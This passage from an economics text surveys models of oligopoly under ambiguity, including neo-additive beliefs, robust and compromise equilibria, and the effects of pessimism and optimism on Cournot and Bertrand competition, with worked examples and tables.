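The version easiest to apply to oligopoly comes from Eichberger and colleagues, who gave each firm a neo-additive belief about its rival. Firm i has a best estimate πᵢ of what firm j will do, a pessimism weight γᵢ and an optimism weight λᵢ. As before, the value Vᵢ(sᵢ) of a choice sᵢ is a weighted average of its expected, best and worst profits across all the rival's possible choices. A best response is a choice that maximises Vᵢ.

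The support of πᵢ is the set of rival choices to which πᵢ gives positive probability. A pair of beliefs is an equilibrium under ambiguity if, for each firm i, every choice in the support of πᵢ is a best response for the rival given the rival's belief. The equilibrium condition determines π₁ and π₂, while the modeller sets γ and λ. If both weights are zero, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

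To find equilibria in which each firm makes one definite choice, we can replace each firm's profit function uᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ) by

Wᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ) = (1−γᵢ−λᵢ) uᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ) + λᵢMᵢ(sᵢ) + γᵢmᵢ(sᵢ)

where sⱼ is the rival's choice and Mᵢ(sᵢ) and mᵢ(sᵢ) are the highest and lowest profits that sᵢ could yield. We then look for a Nash equilibrium of the game with these altered payoffs. Take any such equilibrium (s₁\*, s₂\*), and let each firm's best estimate put probability one on the other's choice. Then Vᵢ(sᵢ) equals Wᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ\*), so sᵢ\* is a best response for each firm, as the definition requires. Standard methods for solving oligopoly models therefore still work.

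Eichberger and colleagues also used the altered game to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof requires each firm to choose from a closed and bounded interval, such as outputs from 0 to 100. Each firm's profit must be continuous in both firms' choices and concave in its own choice, so that its marginal profit never rises as that choice increases. A higher choice by the rival must also either always help the firm or always hurt it.

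The last condition, that higher rival output always lowers a firm's profit, matters only for optimistic firms. The worst-case profit mᵢ is concave because the lowest of several concave functions is always concave, but the highest need not be. Without the condition, an optimistic firm might prefer either of two extreme outputs to anything in between, and its best response could jump from one to the other. The condition ensures that the best case is always the rival's lowest output, so Mᵢ is concave too.

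We can recast a game from Hartmann and Kelsey's *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity* (2024) as a choice of technical standard. Two firms each adopt an advanced standard, a basic standard or neither. A standard pays off only if both firms adopt it, and the advanced one costs more if their choices don't match. The table gives one firm's payoffs, with the altered payoffs for γ = 0.4 and λ = 0 in brackets.

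| Firm's choice | Rival: advanced | Rival: basic | Rival: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 2 (−0.4) | −4 (−4) | −4 (−4) |
| Basic | −1 (−1) | 1 (0.2) | −1 (−1) |
| Neither | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Without ambiguity, all three matching pairs are Nash equilibria. At γ = 0.4, a firm whose best estimate is that its rival will certainly adopt the advanced standard still prefers to adopt neither, because adopting neither is worth 0 and matching the rival is worth −0.4. For any γ, matching on the advanced standard is worth 2 − 6γ and matching on the basic one is worth 1 − 2γ. The advanced equilibrium disappears when γ exceeds 1/3 and the basic one when γ exceeds 1/2. Above 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both firms to adopt neither.

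### Which rival choices count as expected?

If a firm has a single prior, rivals' choices outside the support have probability zero and cannot affect what the firm does. Those choices can affect its decision when it has a set of priors, which has led to a dispute over how to define the support.

If a firm in the standards game has γ = 0.4 and its best estimate is that the rival will certainly choose basic, some of its priors still give the advanced standard a probability of up to 0.4. If the support contained every choice that has positive probability under at least one prior, it would contain all three choices, and all three would have to be best responses for the rival in equilibrium. Hardly any game with ambiguity would then have an equilibrium. Hartmann and Kelsey instead use a definition from Ryan (2002), which includes only choices that have positive probability under every prior. In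 this example, the support then contains only basic, which is also the support of π.

The support of a firm's belief can also be defined as the smallest set of choices whose complement has zero weight in that belief. For a pessimist, this definition also gives the support of π. It fails for an optimist, because a neo-additive belief gives every possible event a weight of at least λ.

The results can depend on how equilibrium is defined. A 1992 version of Dow and Werlang's paper contained two definitions, and its results on cautious play and backward induction relied on one of them.

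In Eichberger and colleagues' definition, a rival's choices outside the support still influence a firm through its best and worst payoffs. They regard this as an advantage because a potential entrant can then stay out for fear of a price war that it does not expect. The drawback is that the worst case may be something the rival would never want to do. A firm may reduce its output because the rival could flood the market, even if doing so would ruin the rival. The modeller can exclude such threats only by restricting the rival's available choices.

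### Ambiguity of a fixed size

With a contaminated prior, the modeller can fix γ and let the equilibrium determine π. For other sets of priors, the modeller needs another way to fix the amount of ambiguity without deciding in advance what the rival will do. Hartmann and Kelsey propose fixing the set's size and shape but not its location.

Hartmann and Kelsey give the example of an urn with 100 white and black balls. If at least 20 are white and at least 40 are black, the probability of drawing white lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If at least 10 are white and at least 50 are black, it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. They treat the ambiguity as equal because the colour of 40 balls is unknown in both cases.

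Now suppose a rival either cuts its price or holds it, and a firm's range for the probability of a cut is 0.4 wide. If the rival holds its price in equilibrium, the range is 0–0.4. If the rival cuts, the range is 0.6–1. The ranges in between run from 0.6p to 0.6p + 0.4, for each p between 0 and 1. Under every prior in these ranges, both choices have positive probability, so the rival must be indifferent between them.

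The existence proof generalises this correspondence. For each rival choice, the set has one location where only that choice is in the support. Mixing these extreme sets with weights p gives another set of the same size and shape, and every location of the set corresponds to exactly one p. The locations can therefore replace mixed strategies, or random choices with known odds, in John Nash's proof. So every game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium for any values of α, provided that some choice has positive probability under every prior.

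With three or more firms, Hartmann and Kelsey assume that any two firms hold the same beliefs about a third and that each firm believes its rivals act independently. They suggest dropping the independence assumption to study a firm that is unsure whether its rivals are colluding.

This generality makes the model hard to refute. In the standards game, Hartmann and Kelsey let the priors disagree only about how likely the advanced standard is relative to the basic one, over a range of width δ. Even so, all nine combinations of choices are equilibria for some values of δ and the two α's. For example, with δ = 2/3, one firm adopts the basic standard and the other adopts neither if the first has α of at most 1/4 and the second has α of at least 3/4. The first firm, which is the more optimistic, expects its rival to adopt neither but adopts the basic standard in the hope of a match. Hartmann and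 Kelsey concede that "a theory that can model almost everything is not very convincing". They suggest narrowing the predictions by giving both firms the same α, or by setting α = 1, which is maxmin expected utility.

### Should any ambiguity remain in equilibrium?

When each firm makes one definite choice in an equilibrium under ambiguity, each firm's best estimate of its rival's choice is correct. A sceptic could object that a firm able to work out the equilibrium knows what its rival will do and has no reason to give the worst case extra weight.

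One reason a firm may be unsure how its rival will act is that the rival may not be rational. In *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in Normal Form Games*, Rothe drops the assumption that players know each other to be rational and argues that a non-rational opponent creates genuine uncertainty. The equilibrium then predicts only what a rational rival would do, and the firm has no comparable theory of what an irrational one would do.

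The firm's knowledge has a different gap in Dow and Werlang's 1993 version of equilibrium. Players are not logically omniscient, meaning they do not know everything that follows from what they know. A firm could therefore know every payoff in the game without being certain what those payoffs imply about its rival.

Eichberger and colleagues suggest that a firm grows more confident as it sees its rival make the same choice repeatedly. If so, the objection is partly right, because γ should be small for firms that have competed for years. The model is more plausible for a new market or an unfamiliar rival, where the firm has no record to learn from. The replies leave the size of γ open, so the modeller has to assume a value or estimate it.

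The objection does not apply when the ambiguity is about facts such as a rival's costs or the state of demand, because a firm can know exactly how its rival behaves without knowing these facts.

### Ambiguity about costs and demand

Atsushi Kajii and Takashi Ui (2005) studied games with multiple priors, in which each player has private information and a set of priors about what the others know. A firm's strategy specifies what it will do for each piece of information it might have, such as each possible level of its own cost. In equilibrium, each firm knows the others' strategies and maximises its lowest expected payoff across its priors.

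In the earlier Bertrand example, a firm's best response to a rival's price p₂ is 30 + 0.25p₂. Suppose the rival charges 30 if its cost is low and 50 if it is high, and the probability of a low cost lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The rival's expected price is then between 34 and 46. A low rival price reduces the firm's profit, so the worst-case prior gives an expected price of 34 and the firm charges 38.50. If it put the probability of a low cost at 0.5, it would charge 40. The firm is unsure what price it will face only because it does not know the rival's cost.

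Robust games, which Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced in 2006, do not use probabilities. Each firm knows only that a parameter θ lies in a set, and it maximises its lowest profit over that set. This is a special case of the maxmin rule in which the set of priors contains every distribution over the possible values of θ. A robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which these worst-case profits are the payoffs, so it exists if each firm's profit is continuous and is concave in its own choice, and the choice sets are closed, bounded and convex.

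The worst value of θ can depend on what the firm does, so robust games behave differently from ordinary ones. Crespi and colleagues give an example that we can read as competition in output. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y sells at a price of 1 + θ(1−x) − y and has no costs. If both firms know that θ is 0.6, each produces 0.73 in the only equilibrium. If they know only that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.8, the worst value is 0.1 for outputs below 1 and 0.8 for outputs above 1. At an output of exactly 1, θ does not affect the price, and a firm chooses that output whenever its rival produces between 0.2 and 0.9.

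The game now has seven equilibria. In one of them both firms produce 0.92, but in the other six the firms produce different amounts, such as 1 and 0.5, even though they are identical. Only the symmetric equilibrium remains as the range shrinks towards 0.6.

Crespi and colleagues also calculate how much profit a firm loses by being cautious. If θ is 0.6, each firm in the symmetric equilibrium earns 0.12, but could earn 0.19 by cutting its output to 0.57 if its rival's output stayed the same. They prove that in any robust equilibrium, each firm's profit at the estimated parameter value is within some amount ε of the most it could earn given what its rivals do. Conversely, any outcome in which every firm is within ε of its best profit is a robust equilibrium for some set of parameter values. A robust game therefore predicts little unless the modeller has independent grounds for choosing the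 set.

Worst-case reasoning can also produce too many equilibria within a single game. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) gives an example in which two people choose among four meeting places on a street. Each wants above all to meet the other and, after that, to meet somewhere close, but neither knows where the other starts. If one person's destination depends on their starting point, no choice by the other guarantees a meeting. All four places then have the same worst outcome, failing to meet, so a worst-case player is indifferent among them. More than 96 per cent of the possible pairs of plans are equilibria, including one in which both people go to whichever end of the street is further from where they start.

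Nehama notes that firms choosing a technology face a similar problem, and proposes that when two choices have the same worst outcome, a firm picks the one with the better best outcome. This rule removes the implausible equilibria in the example, but leaves some simple games with no equilibrium.

### Limiting the loss in every state

In *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021) reject the worst-case rule because it can lead to implausible behaviour. Under this rule, Bertrand firms that sell identical goods and do not know each other's costs shut down, since a rival with lower costs might undercut any profitable price.

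In one alternative, each firm knows its rivals' strategies but not the true state. For each action and possible state, it calculates its loss, which is the extra profit it could have earned by knowing that state. It then chooses the action that minimizes its largest loss. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game, and with a single prior it reduces to the standard equilibrium for games with private information.

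Their Cournot example has two firms with no costs and an unknown demand curve. The firms know that price lies between a₁ − b₁Q and a₂ − b₂Q, where Q is total output and the second line is the higher one, and that the slope of demand lies between those of the two lines. If demand is a − bQ and the rival produces r, the firm's ideal output is (a/b − r)/2. Producing d units more or less than that reduces profit by bd². The firm risks producing too much if demand is at its lowest and too little if demand is at its highest, so it chooses the output at which these two losses are equal. In equilibrium each firm produces

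q\* = (a₁/√b₁ + a₂/√b₂) / (3(√b₁ + √b₂)).

In this example, the lowest demand is 90 − 1.1Q and the highest is 110 − 0.9Q. The next table compares this equilibrium with those for maxmin firms, which plan for the lowest demand, and for firms that rely on a single estimate of 100 − Q. Losses are calculated with the rival's output held fixed.

| Firms' rule | Output of each firm | Loss if demand is lowest | Loss if demand is highest |
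|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 33.7 | 101 | 101 |
| Maxmin | 27.3 | 0 | 367 |
| Single estimate | 33.3 | 91 | 111 |

The compromise firms lose at most 101, about 4 per cent of the 2,500 that a monopolist would earn if demand were 100 − Q. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk calculate that the figure is about 1 per cent with half as much uncertainty, and conclude that such firms would gain little by forming more detailed beliefs about demand.

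Compromise firms produce slightly more when demand is more uncertain, whereas maxmin firms produce less as the lowest possible demand falls. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk find that as uncertainty grows, compromise firms become more competitive in quantities and less competitive in prices. In the models of Eichberger and colleagues, pessimism about a rival's choices has the opposite effects. How uncertainty affects competition therefore depends on what the firms are unsure about and which rule they use.

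## What does pessimism do to output when firms compete in quantities?

When firms compete in quantities, pessimism about a rival usually lowers output and raises the price. A firm that gives extra weight to the chance that its rival will produce a lot expects to gain less from producing more. Eichberger and colleagues solved a duopoly model in which the size of this effect can be calculated.

### Solving the duopoly

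Two firms produce identical goods in quantities x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The price is 1 − x₁ − x₂, or zero if total output exceeds 1. Each unit costs c to make. Demand falls to zero at a price of 1, so c = 0.2 means that the unit cost is a fifth of that price.

Each firm has a neo-additive belief about the other's output. In firm 1's best case, the rival produces nothing and the price is 1 − x₁. In its worst case, the rival floods the market and the price falls to zero, so firm 1 loses its production cost of cx₁. If its best estimate is that the rival will produce x₂, it values an output of x₁ at

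V₁ = λx₁(1 − x₁) + (1−γ−λ)x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) − cx₁.

The worst case adds no revenue, so γ appears only as a reduction in the weight on the best estimate. The firm pays its production cost in every case, so that term keeps its full weight. At the output with the highest value, the weighted average of marginal revenue equals the unit cost:

λ(1 − 2x₁) + (1−γ−λ)(1 − 2x₁ − x₂) = c.

Solving for x₁ gives firm 1's best response:

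x₁ = [1 − γ − c − (1−γ−λ)x₂] / [2(1−γ)].

If both firms have the same weights, they produce the same output x in equilibrium. Setting x₁ = x₂ = x gives

x = (1−γ−c)/(3−3γ−λ) and p = 1 − 2x = (1−γ−λ+2c)/(3−3γ−λ).

With both weights at zero, each firm produces the Nash output of (1−c)/3. If γ is 1−c or more, neither firm produces anything.

Greater optimism (λ) always raises output (x) if the firms produce at all. The effect of pessimism (γ) depends on the sign of λ − 3c, because the derivative of x with respect to γ is (λ−3c)/(3−3γ−λ)². Output falls as pessimism rises if λ is below 3c. Eichberger and colleagues consider this the normal case because they do not expect optimism to have a large effect.

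When production is cheap, however, a little optimism reverses the result. With c = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 increases each firm's output from 0.338 to 0.343. The extra pessimism takes weight from the best estimate and leaves λ unchanged, so the case in which the firm has the market to itself counts for more relative to the best estimate.

In a later version of the paper, Eichberger and colleagues instead raise γ and λ in fixed proportion. More ambiguity then lowers output if the best case receives less than 3c/(1+2c) of the combined weight. At c = 0.2, the threshold is 43 per cent.

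### The numbers for pessimistic firms

The next table uses c = 0.2 and λ = 0. Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid.

| γ | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.071 | 0.142 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 | 0.111 | 0.778 | 0.064 | 0.025 |

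Moderate pessimism raises both firms' profits and leaves buyers worse off. At γ = 0.5 the firms together produce 0.4, the monopoly output, which maximizes their joint profit. At higher γ they produce less than this, and their profits fall. Once γ exceeds 2/3, they earn less than they would without pessimism.

These are the profits the firms actually earn at their equilibrium outputs. The value the firms place on their positions falls as γ rises, from 0.071 with no pessimism to 0.05 at γ = 0.2 and 0.02 at γ = 0.5.

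A firm gains from its rival's pessimism, not its own. If firm 1 has γ = 0.2 and firm 2 has γ = 0, firm 1 produces 0.233 and earns 0.066, less than the 0.071 it would earn if neither were pessimistic. Firm 2 expands its output to 0.283 and earns 0.080. An owner may therefore do better by hiring an optimistic manager.

### Pessimism as a higher unit cost

With λ = 0, the firm's objective can be rewritten as

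V₁ = (1−γ)[x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) − (c/(1−γ))x₁].

The factor 1−γ in front does not affect which output is best, so the firm produces what a firm that maximizes expected profit would produce with a unit cost of c/(1−γ). At c = 0.2 and γ = 0.2, this effective cost is 0.25, and the standard Cournot formula gives an output of (1 − 0.25)/3 = 0.25, as in the table. The result holds for any demand curve, not just a straight line, if the price is zero in the worst case.

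If c is zero, the effective cost is also zero, and pessimism has no effect, so each firm produces 1/3 at any γ below 1. A firm sets its average marginal revenue across the best estimate and the flooded market equal to its unit cost, which here is zero. Marginal revenue is zero in a flooded market because extra output brings in no revenue. When each firm produces 1/3, marginal revenue is also zero under the best estimate, so moving weight from the best estimate to the flooded market does not change the average.

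In this version of the model, pessimism should therefore matter most where production is expensive. Output falls to the joint-monopoly level only when γ reaches (1−c)/(1+3c), which is 0.2 when c is 0.5 and 0.83 when c is 0.05.

### Could pessimism be mistaken for collusion?

Regulators often suspect firms in an oligopoly of colluding, even without clear evidence of an agreement. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion could explain why output in some of these markets is below the Nash level.

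The table supports the suggestion in one respect, since two firms with γ = 0.5 produce exactly what a cartel would. They also don't need to enforce an agreement. In a cartel where each member produces 0.2, a member that secretly raised its output to 0.3 would earn 0.09 instead of 0.08, so the cartel has to deter cheating. A firm with γ = 0.5 has no incentive to raise its output, because it values an output of 0.2 at 0.020 and an output of 0.3 at only 0.015.

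However, the two explanations differ in how the price responds to cost. A cartel facing this demand curve charges (1+c)/2, so if the unit cost rises by 0.03, the price rises by 0.015. Two competing firms that maximize expected profit would raise the price by 0.02. Two competing firms with γ = 0.5 would raise it by 0.04, because pessimism doubles their effective cost. An investigator who knew the demand curve and could observe a change in costs might therefore be able to tell a cartel from two competing pessimistic firms.

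The age of the market is another clue, since γ should be small where the same firms have competed for years.

### A less extreme worst case

A price of zero is a severe worst case, and Eichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of best and worst cases may seem arbitrary. They say the results hold as long as the worst case is a rival output above the Nash level and the best case is a rival output below it.

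We can check this by assuming that the most the rival could produce is q, and that the price would still be positive if it did. With λ = 0, firm 1's value becomes

V₁ = x₁[1 − x₁ − (1−γ)x₂ − γq − c].

The firm acts as if its rival's output were the weighted average (1−γ)x₂ + γq. Its best response is half of 1 − c − (1−γ)x₂ − γq, and in a symmetric equilibrium each firm produces

x = (1−c−γq)/(3−γ).

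As Eichberger and colleagues said, output falls as γ rises whenever q exceeds the Nash output, (1−c)/3. But the zero-cost result no longer holds. With c = 0 and q = 0.5, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 lowers each firm's output from 0.333 to 0.3. The next table compares worst cases.

| Worst case | c = 0.2, γ = 0.2 | c = 0.2, γ = 0.5 | c = 0, γ = 0.2 | c = 0, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls to zero | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
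| Rival produces 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.200 | 0.314 | 0.280 |
| Rival produces 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.321 | 0.300 |
| Rival produces 0.4 | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.320 |

A more severe worst case does not always make a firm more cautious. At c = 0.2 and γ = 0.2, for example, the firms produce less when they fear a rival output of 0.6 than when they fear a price of zero. When the price is low but positive, each extra unit lowers the price the firm gets for everything it sells, whereas at a price of zero extra output cannot reduce revenue any further.

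Pessimism is less easily mistaken for collusion when the worst case is milder. A rival with the same unit cost that maximises its profit would never produce more than the monopoly output, (1−c)/2, whatever it expected firm 1 to do. If firms fear nothing worse than that, the worst-case rival output q is 0.4 at c = 0.2, and each firm's output reaches the joint-monopoly level of 0.2 only at γ = 1, when firms ignore their best estimates. But the cost test then distinguishes pessimism from collusion less clearly. An increase in both firms' unit cost lowers the monopoly output, which makes the worst case milder, so the price rises by only (2−γ)/(3−γ) times the increase. This fraction falls from two-thirds with no pessimism to a half at γ = 1, the same as for a cartel.

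According to *Duopolistic competition with multiple scenarios and different attitudes toward uncertainty* (Monroy, Caraballo and Mármol, 2018), Eichberger and Kelsey showed in 2002 that ambiguity lowers total output in Cournot oligopolies with any number of identical firms.

### Cartels without agreement, and free entry

Boff and Werlang (1998), in *Cournot Competition Under Knightian Uncertainty*, had already found what they call a collusive effect. They applied Dow and Werlang's equilibrium to a Cournot market in which firms are unsure about one another's outputs. They described the equilibrium using only the firms' degrees of uncertainty aversion, which can lead to anything from ordinary Cournot competition to a cartel or no production at all. Most theories of collusion rely on threats of future punishment, but the cartel outcome here does not, because the firms compete only once.

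*Oligopolistic competition under knightian uncertainty*, a 1996 working paper that applies the same theorem, finds that firms that are averse enough to uncertainty produce less in total than a monopolist would. It also links the degree of aversion to the Lerner index, the gap between price and unit cost as a share of the price. The effective-cost formula suggests why. With very many firms, the price falls to the unit cost c if there is no pessimism but only to c/(1−γ) if there is, so pessimism raises the Lerner index from zero to γ. At c = 0.2 and γ = 0.2, for example, the price is 0.25, a fifth of which is margin.

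These results take the number of firms as given. When Boff and Werlang let firms enter and leave freely, weak or moderate uncertainty aversion still makes each firm produce less. But industry output can be higher if the market is large or entry is easy. The extra output must come from additional firms, which have room to enter because existing firms produce less. Boff and Werlang conclude that under free entry, ambiguity should help to prevent individual firms from gaining monopoly power. The collusive effect is therefore most relevant to markets that are hard to enter.

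### Optimists against pessimists

In *Cournot Oligopoly Under Strategic Uncertainty with Optimistic and Pessimistic Firms*, Fontini (2005) studied a market with both optimistic and pessimistic firms. As in Boff and Werlang's model, the firms are unsure about their rivals' outputs. Fontini proved that optimists earn more than pessimists when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is high, only optimists produce, and they make losses.

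The duopoly above can reproduce the first result. Let c be 0.2 again, with firm 1 putting a weight of 0.1 on its best case and none on its worst, and firm 2 putting 0.1 on its worst case and none on its best. Firm 1 produces 0.290 and earns 0.077, while firm 2 produces 0.244 and earns 0.065. The optimist expands because it hopes its rival will produce little. The pessimist correctly predicts this expansion and cuts back further.

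Optimists lose money only when there are enough of them to flood the market together. If the weights rise to 0.8, a pessimist's effective cost is 1, the price at which nobody buys, so it produces nothing. A single optimist would then be a profitable monopolist. Two would each produce 0.364 and still make a small profit. But three would each produce 0.375, which would drive the price to zero, and each would lose 0.075. Each knows what the others are likely to produce but puts most of the weight on the possibility that they will produce nothing.

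Fontini relates the results to market maturity. If uncertainty is highest when a market is new, optimists would dominate its early years and lose money, and pessimists would join later, when uncertainty had fallen. However, the model compares markets with different amounts of uncertainty and does not follow one market over time, so it does not show whether the early optimists would survive their losses.

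### Ambiguity about demand

In the models so far, firms know the demand curve but are unsure about their rivals. In the model by Monroy and colleagues, two firms are unsure about demand but not about each other. They choose outputs before learning which of several demand curves is the true one, and have no probabilities for the curves. Monroy and colleagues work out the equilibria for firms with extreme or neutral attitudes to this uncertainty.

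If one demand curve lies below the others at every output, pessimistic firms plan for that one. When the curves cross, the worst one depends on how much the firms produce. Suppose the price is either 1 − Q or 0.7 − 0.5Q, where Q is total output, and the unit cost is 0.2. The curves cross at Q = 0.6, where both give a price of 0.4. The second curve gives the lower price below that output, and the first gives the lower price above it.

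A pessimistic firm therefore faces a demand curve with a kink at a total output of 0.6. If it produces more, it fears the steep line, on which extra output lowers the price quickly. If it produces less, it fears the flat line, on which cutting back raises the price only slightly. When the two firms' outputs add up to 0.6 and each is between 0.2 and 0.4, neither change looks worthwhile, so every such pair is an equilibrium. One firm may produce twice as much as the other even though the two are identical.

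In this example the pessimists also produce more than firms that maximize expected profit. If both firms thought the two demand lines equally likely, they would expect a price of 0.85 − 0.75Q and produce 0.578 in total. The rule that pessimism lowers output applies when firms fear a rival's output, and does not carry over to doubts about the slope of demand.

### Naive forecasts and chaotic output

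Firms in all these models forecast their rivals' equilibrium choices correctly, even if they do not fully trust the forecast. *Ambiguity aversion as a route to randomness in a duopoly game* (Radi and Gardini, 2023) drops this assumption. Two firms choose outputs repeatedly, and each expects the other to repeat its last output.

A firm has no costs and sells at a price of 1 − bx − dy, where x is its own output and y is its rival's. It does not know b, the effect of its own output on the price, or d, the effect of its rival's. It is unsure about d because it does not know how similar the two products are and thinks there may be other firms in the market. If the products are identical, d/b is the number of rivals. The firm considers two cases, high b with low d and low b with high d, and chooses x to maximise the lower of its two possible profits.

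In one of Radi and Gardini's examples, b = 0.3 and d = 0 in the first case, and b = 0.1 and d = 0.25 in the second. The firm's best response to an expected rival output of y then has four parts.

| Expected rival output | Best response | What the firm plans for |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.33 | 1.67 | The first case |
| 1.33 to 2 | 1.25y | Both cases, which give the same price |
| 2 to 4 | 5 − 1.25y | The second case |
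| Above 4 | 0 | The second case, in which it cannot sell at a profit |

In the second row, the firm produces more when it expects its rival to produce more, which does not happen in a standard Cournot model with linear demand. The firm chooses 1.25y because at any lower output the second case is worse, and in that case it would want to expand, while at any higher output the first case is worse, and it would want to cut back.

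If both firms start at an output of 2, their outputs in the following periods are 2.50, 1.88, 2.34, 2.07, 2.41, 1.98 and 2.48, and the sequence never settles or repeats. Near the symmetric equilibrium at 2.22, a firm's best response moves by 1.25 units for each unit of change in the rival's output. Any gap between output and the equilibrium therefore grows by a quarter each period until the firms reach another part of the best response. If both firms knew that b and d were 0.2, output would settle at 1.67, with the gap from that level halving each period.

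Radi and Gardini proved that chaos of this kind occurs when the two cases differ more in d than in b and the high value of d is more than twice the low value of b. The second condition means that each firm thinks it may have more than two rivals, although it has only one. This resembles Theocharis's 1960 finding that, with naive forecasts and no ambiguity, output fails to settle at the Cournot equilibrium if there are more than three firms.

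*A robust route to randomness in a simple Cournot duopoly game* (Radi, Gardini and Goldbaum, 2023) extends the model to firms with different beliefs. One firm considers two possible worst cases and the other only one. The game can then have up to five equilibria, and chaos can arise even if both firms' beliefs are consistent with having a single rival.

In a chaotic market, the maxmin rule no longer protects firms as intended. A firm that expects its rival to produce 2.50 chooses 1.88, which guarantees the highest profit against that output. But the rival reasons the same way and also produces 1.88, so the firm has guarded against the wrong output. Radi and Gardini describe chaos as both a result and a source of uncertainty about profit.

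The naive forecasts matter as much here as the ambiguity. In the example, outputs alternate between high and low, and a firm that noticed the pattern would stop expecting its rival to repeat its previous output, but Radi and Gardini's firms never learn this.

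## What does pessimism do when firms compete in prices or product design?

Pessimism about a rival usually lowers prices when firms compete in prices and raises them when firms compete in quantities. Eichberger and colleagues derived both results from the same kind of belief.

### Solving the price model

Two firms sell similar but not identical goods. A firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells a + bp₂ − dp₁ units, and each unit costs c to make. In the firm's worst case, the rival cuts its price to c. In its best case, the rival charges some price K above the equilibrium price. With neo-additive beliefs, the firm values a price of p₁ at

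V₁ = (p₁ − c)[a − dp₁ + b((1−γ−λ)p₂ + γc + λK)].

The firm acts as if its rival charged a weighted average of p₂, c and K. Its best response is

p₁ = [a + dc + b((1−γ−λ)p₂ + γc + λK)] / (2d).

If λ = 0 and both firms have the same γ, each charges

p = (a + dc + bγc) / (2d − b(1−γ)).

The table uses a = 10, b = 1, d = 2 and c = 1. Consumer surplus covers both goods.

| γ | Price | Sales of each firm | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
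|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.81 | 6.19 | 17.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.57 | 6.43 | 16.5 | 41.3 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 6.75 | 15.2 | 45.6 |

Eichberger and colleagues show that the price is a weighted average of the Nash price and the price the firm fears. The weight on the feared price is bγ/(2d − b + bγ), which is 1/16 at γ = 0.2, so a Nash price of 4 and a feared price of 1 give a price of about 3.81. The weight rises as the goods become closer substitutes (a higher b). Even at γ = 1 the price stays well above cost, because a firm keeps some customers when its rival sells at cost.

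The size of the effect depends on how bad the worst case is. A profit-maximising rival that expected its competitor to charge at least 1 would never charge less than 3.25. If firms take 3.25 as the worst case, a γ of 0.2 lowers the price only to 3.95.

Enough optimism reverses the result. If γ and λ rise in fixed proportion, the price rises when λ makes up more than (p_N − c)/(K − c) of their sum, where p_N is the Nash price. With K = 5, this threshold is three-quarters.

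### Why the effect changes direction

A pessimistic firm fears the action by its rival that would hurt it most, which is a high output in the quantity model and a low price in this one. Either would reduce demand for the firm's own product, so the firm would like to sell less and charge less, but it controls only one of the two. Under quantity competition it cuts its output, and since the rival doesn't produce as much as it feared, the price ends up higher. If the firms compete in prices instead, it cuts its price and sells more than it feared, because the rival doesn't sell at cost.

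The rival also reacts differently than under quantity competition, where one firm's pessimism raised its rival's profit. If only firm 1 has γ = 0.2, it charges 3.84 and firm 2 responds by charging 3.96. Firm 1's profit falls from 18 to 17.8 and firm 2's falls further, to 17.5.

A regulator who does not know whether firms compete in quantities or prices cannot tell whether pessimism helps or harms buyers. If the regulator published firms' plans to make them less unsure about each other, output would normally rise under quantity competition, which would benefit buyers. In the price model, the same policy would harm buyers, since lowering γ from 0.5 to 0 would raise the price from 3.57 to 4.

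Pessimism also complicates the search for cartels, because it can resemble collusion under quantity competition and hide it under price competition. If two firms with γ = 0.5 secretly agreed to charge 4, they would raise the price by 12 per cent, but an investigator using the expected-profit model would see no sign of collusion in the price, because 4 is exactly what that model predicts under competition.

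### Hiring an optimistic manager

Suppose an owner who wants to maximise expected profit can hand control to a manager with different beliefs, while the rival remains an ordinary profit maximiser. Eichberger and colleagues find that, under both kinds of competition, the owner gains by choosing a manager more optimistic than the owner. They call this unusual because most such results reverse from one kind to the other.

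The manager's optimism commits the firm to a choice the owner would not otherwise make. The best commitment is what a market leader would choose, moving first and knowing that its rival will adjust. In the quantity model with c = 0.2, a leader produces 0.4 instead of 0.267. Its rival then cuts back to 0.2, and the leader's profit rises from 0.071 to 0.080. A manager with λ = 1 would also produce 0.4, believing that the rival will produce nothing. A manager with λ = 0.1 would produce 0.284 and earn the owner 0.073.

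In the price example, a leader charges 4.21 and its rival responds with 4.05. If K is 5, a manager with λ = 0.85 and no pessimism would set the leader's price. The owner's profit rises only from 18 to 18.08. The rival earns 18.65 because it can raise its own price and still slightly undercut the leader.

Buyers gain from the optimist in the quantity model, where the price falls from 0.467 to 0.4, but lose in the price model. If both owners in the quantity model hired complete optimists, each firm would produce 0.4, the price would fall to cost and neither firm would make a profit. In the price model, the price would rise to 4.06 if both owners hired managers with λ = 0.2, and each would earn 18.2.

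Under quantity competition, paying a manager partly on revenue has the same effect as hiring an optimist, as John Vickers showed in 1985. Under price competition, revenue-based pay would hurt the firm, because a manager who cares about revenue charges less. Optimists may also be cheaper to hire, since a manager who expects high profits will accept a smaller share of them.

The strategy works only if the rival can observe the manager's attitude. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that managers' speeches and reports could reveal it. A speech is weak evidence, though, because a cautious manager could give the same speech.

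### Identical goods with uncertain demand and costs

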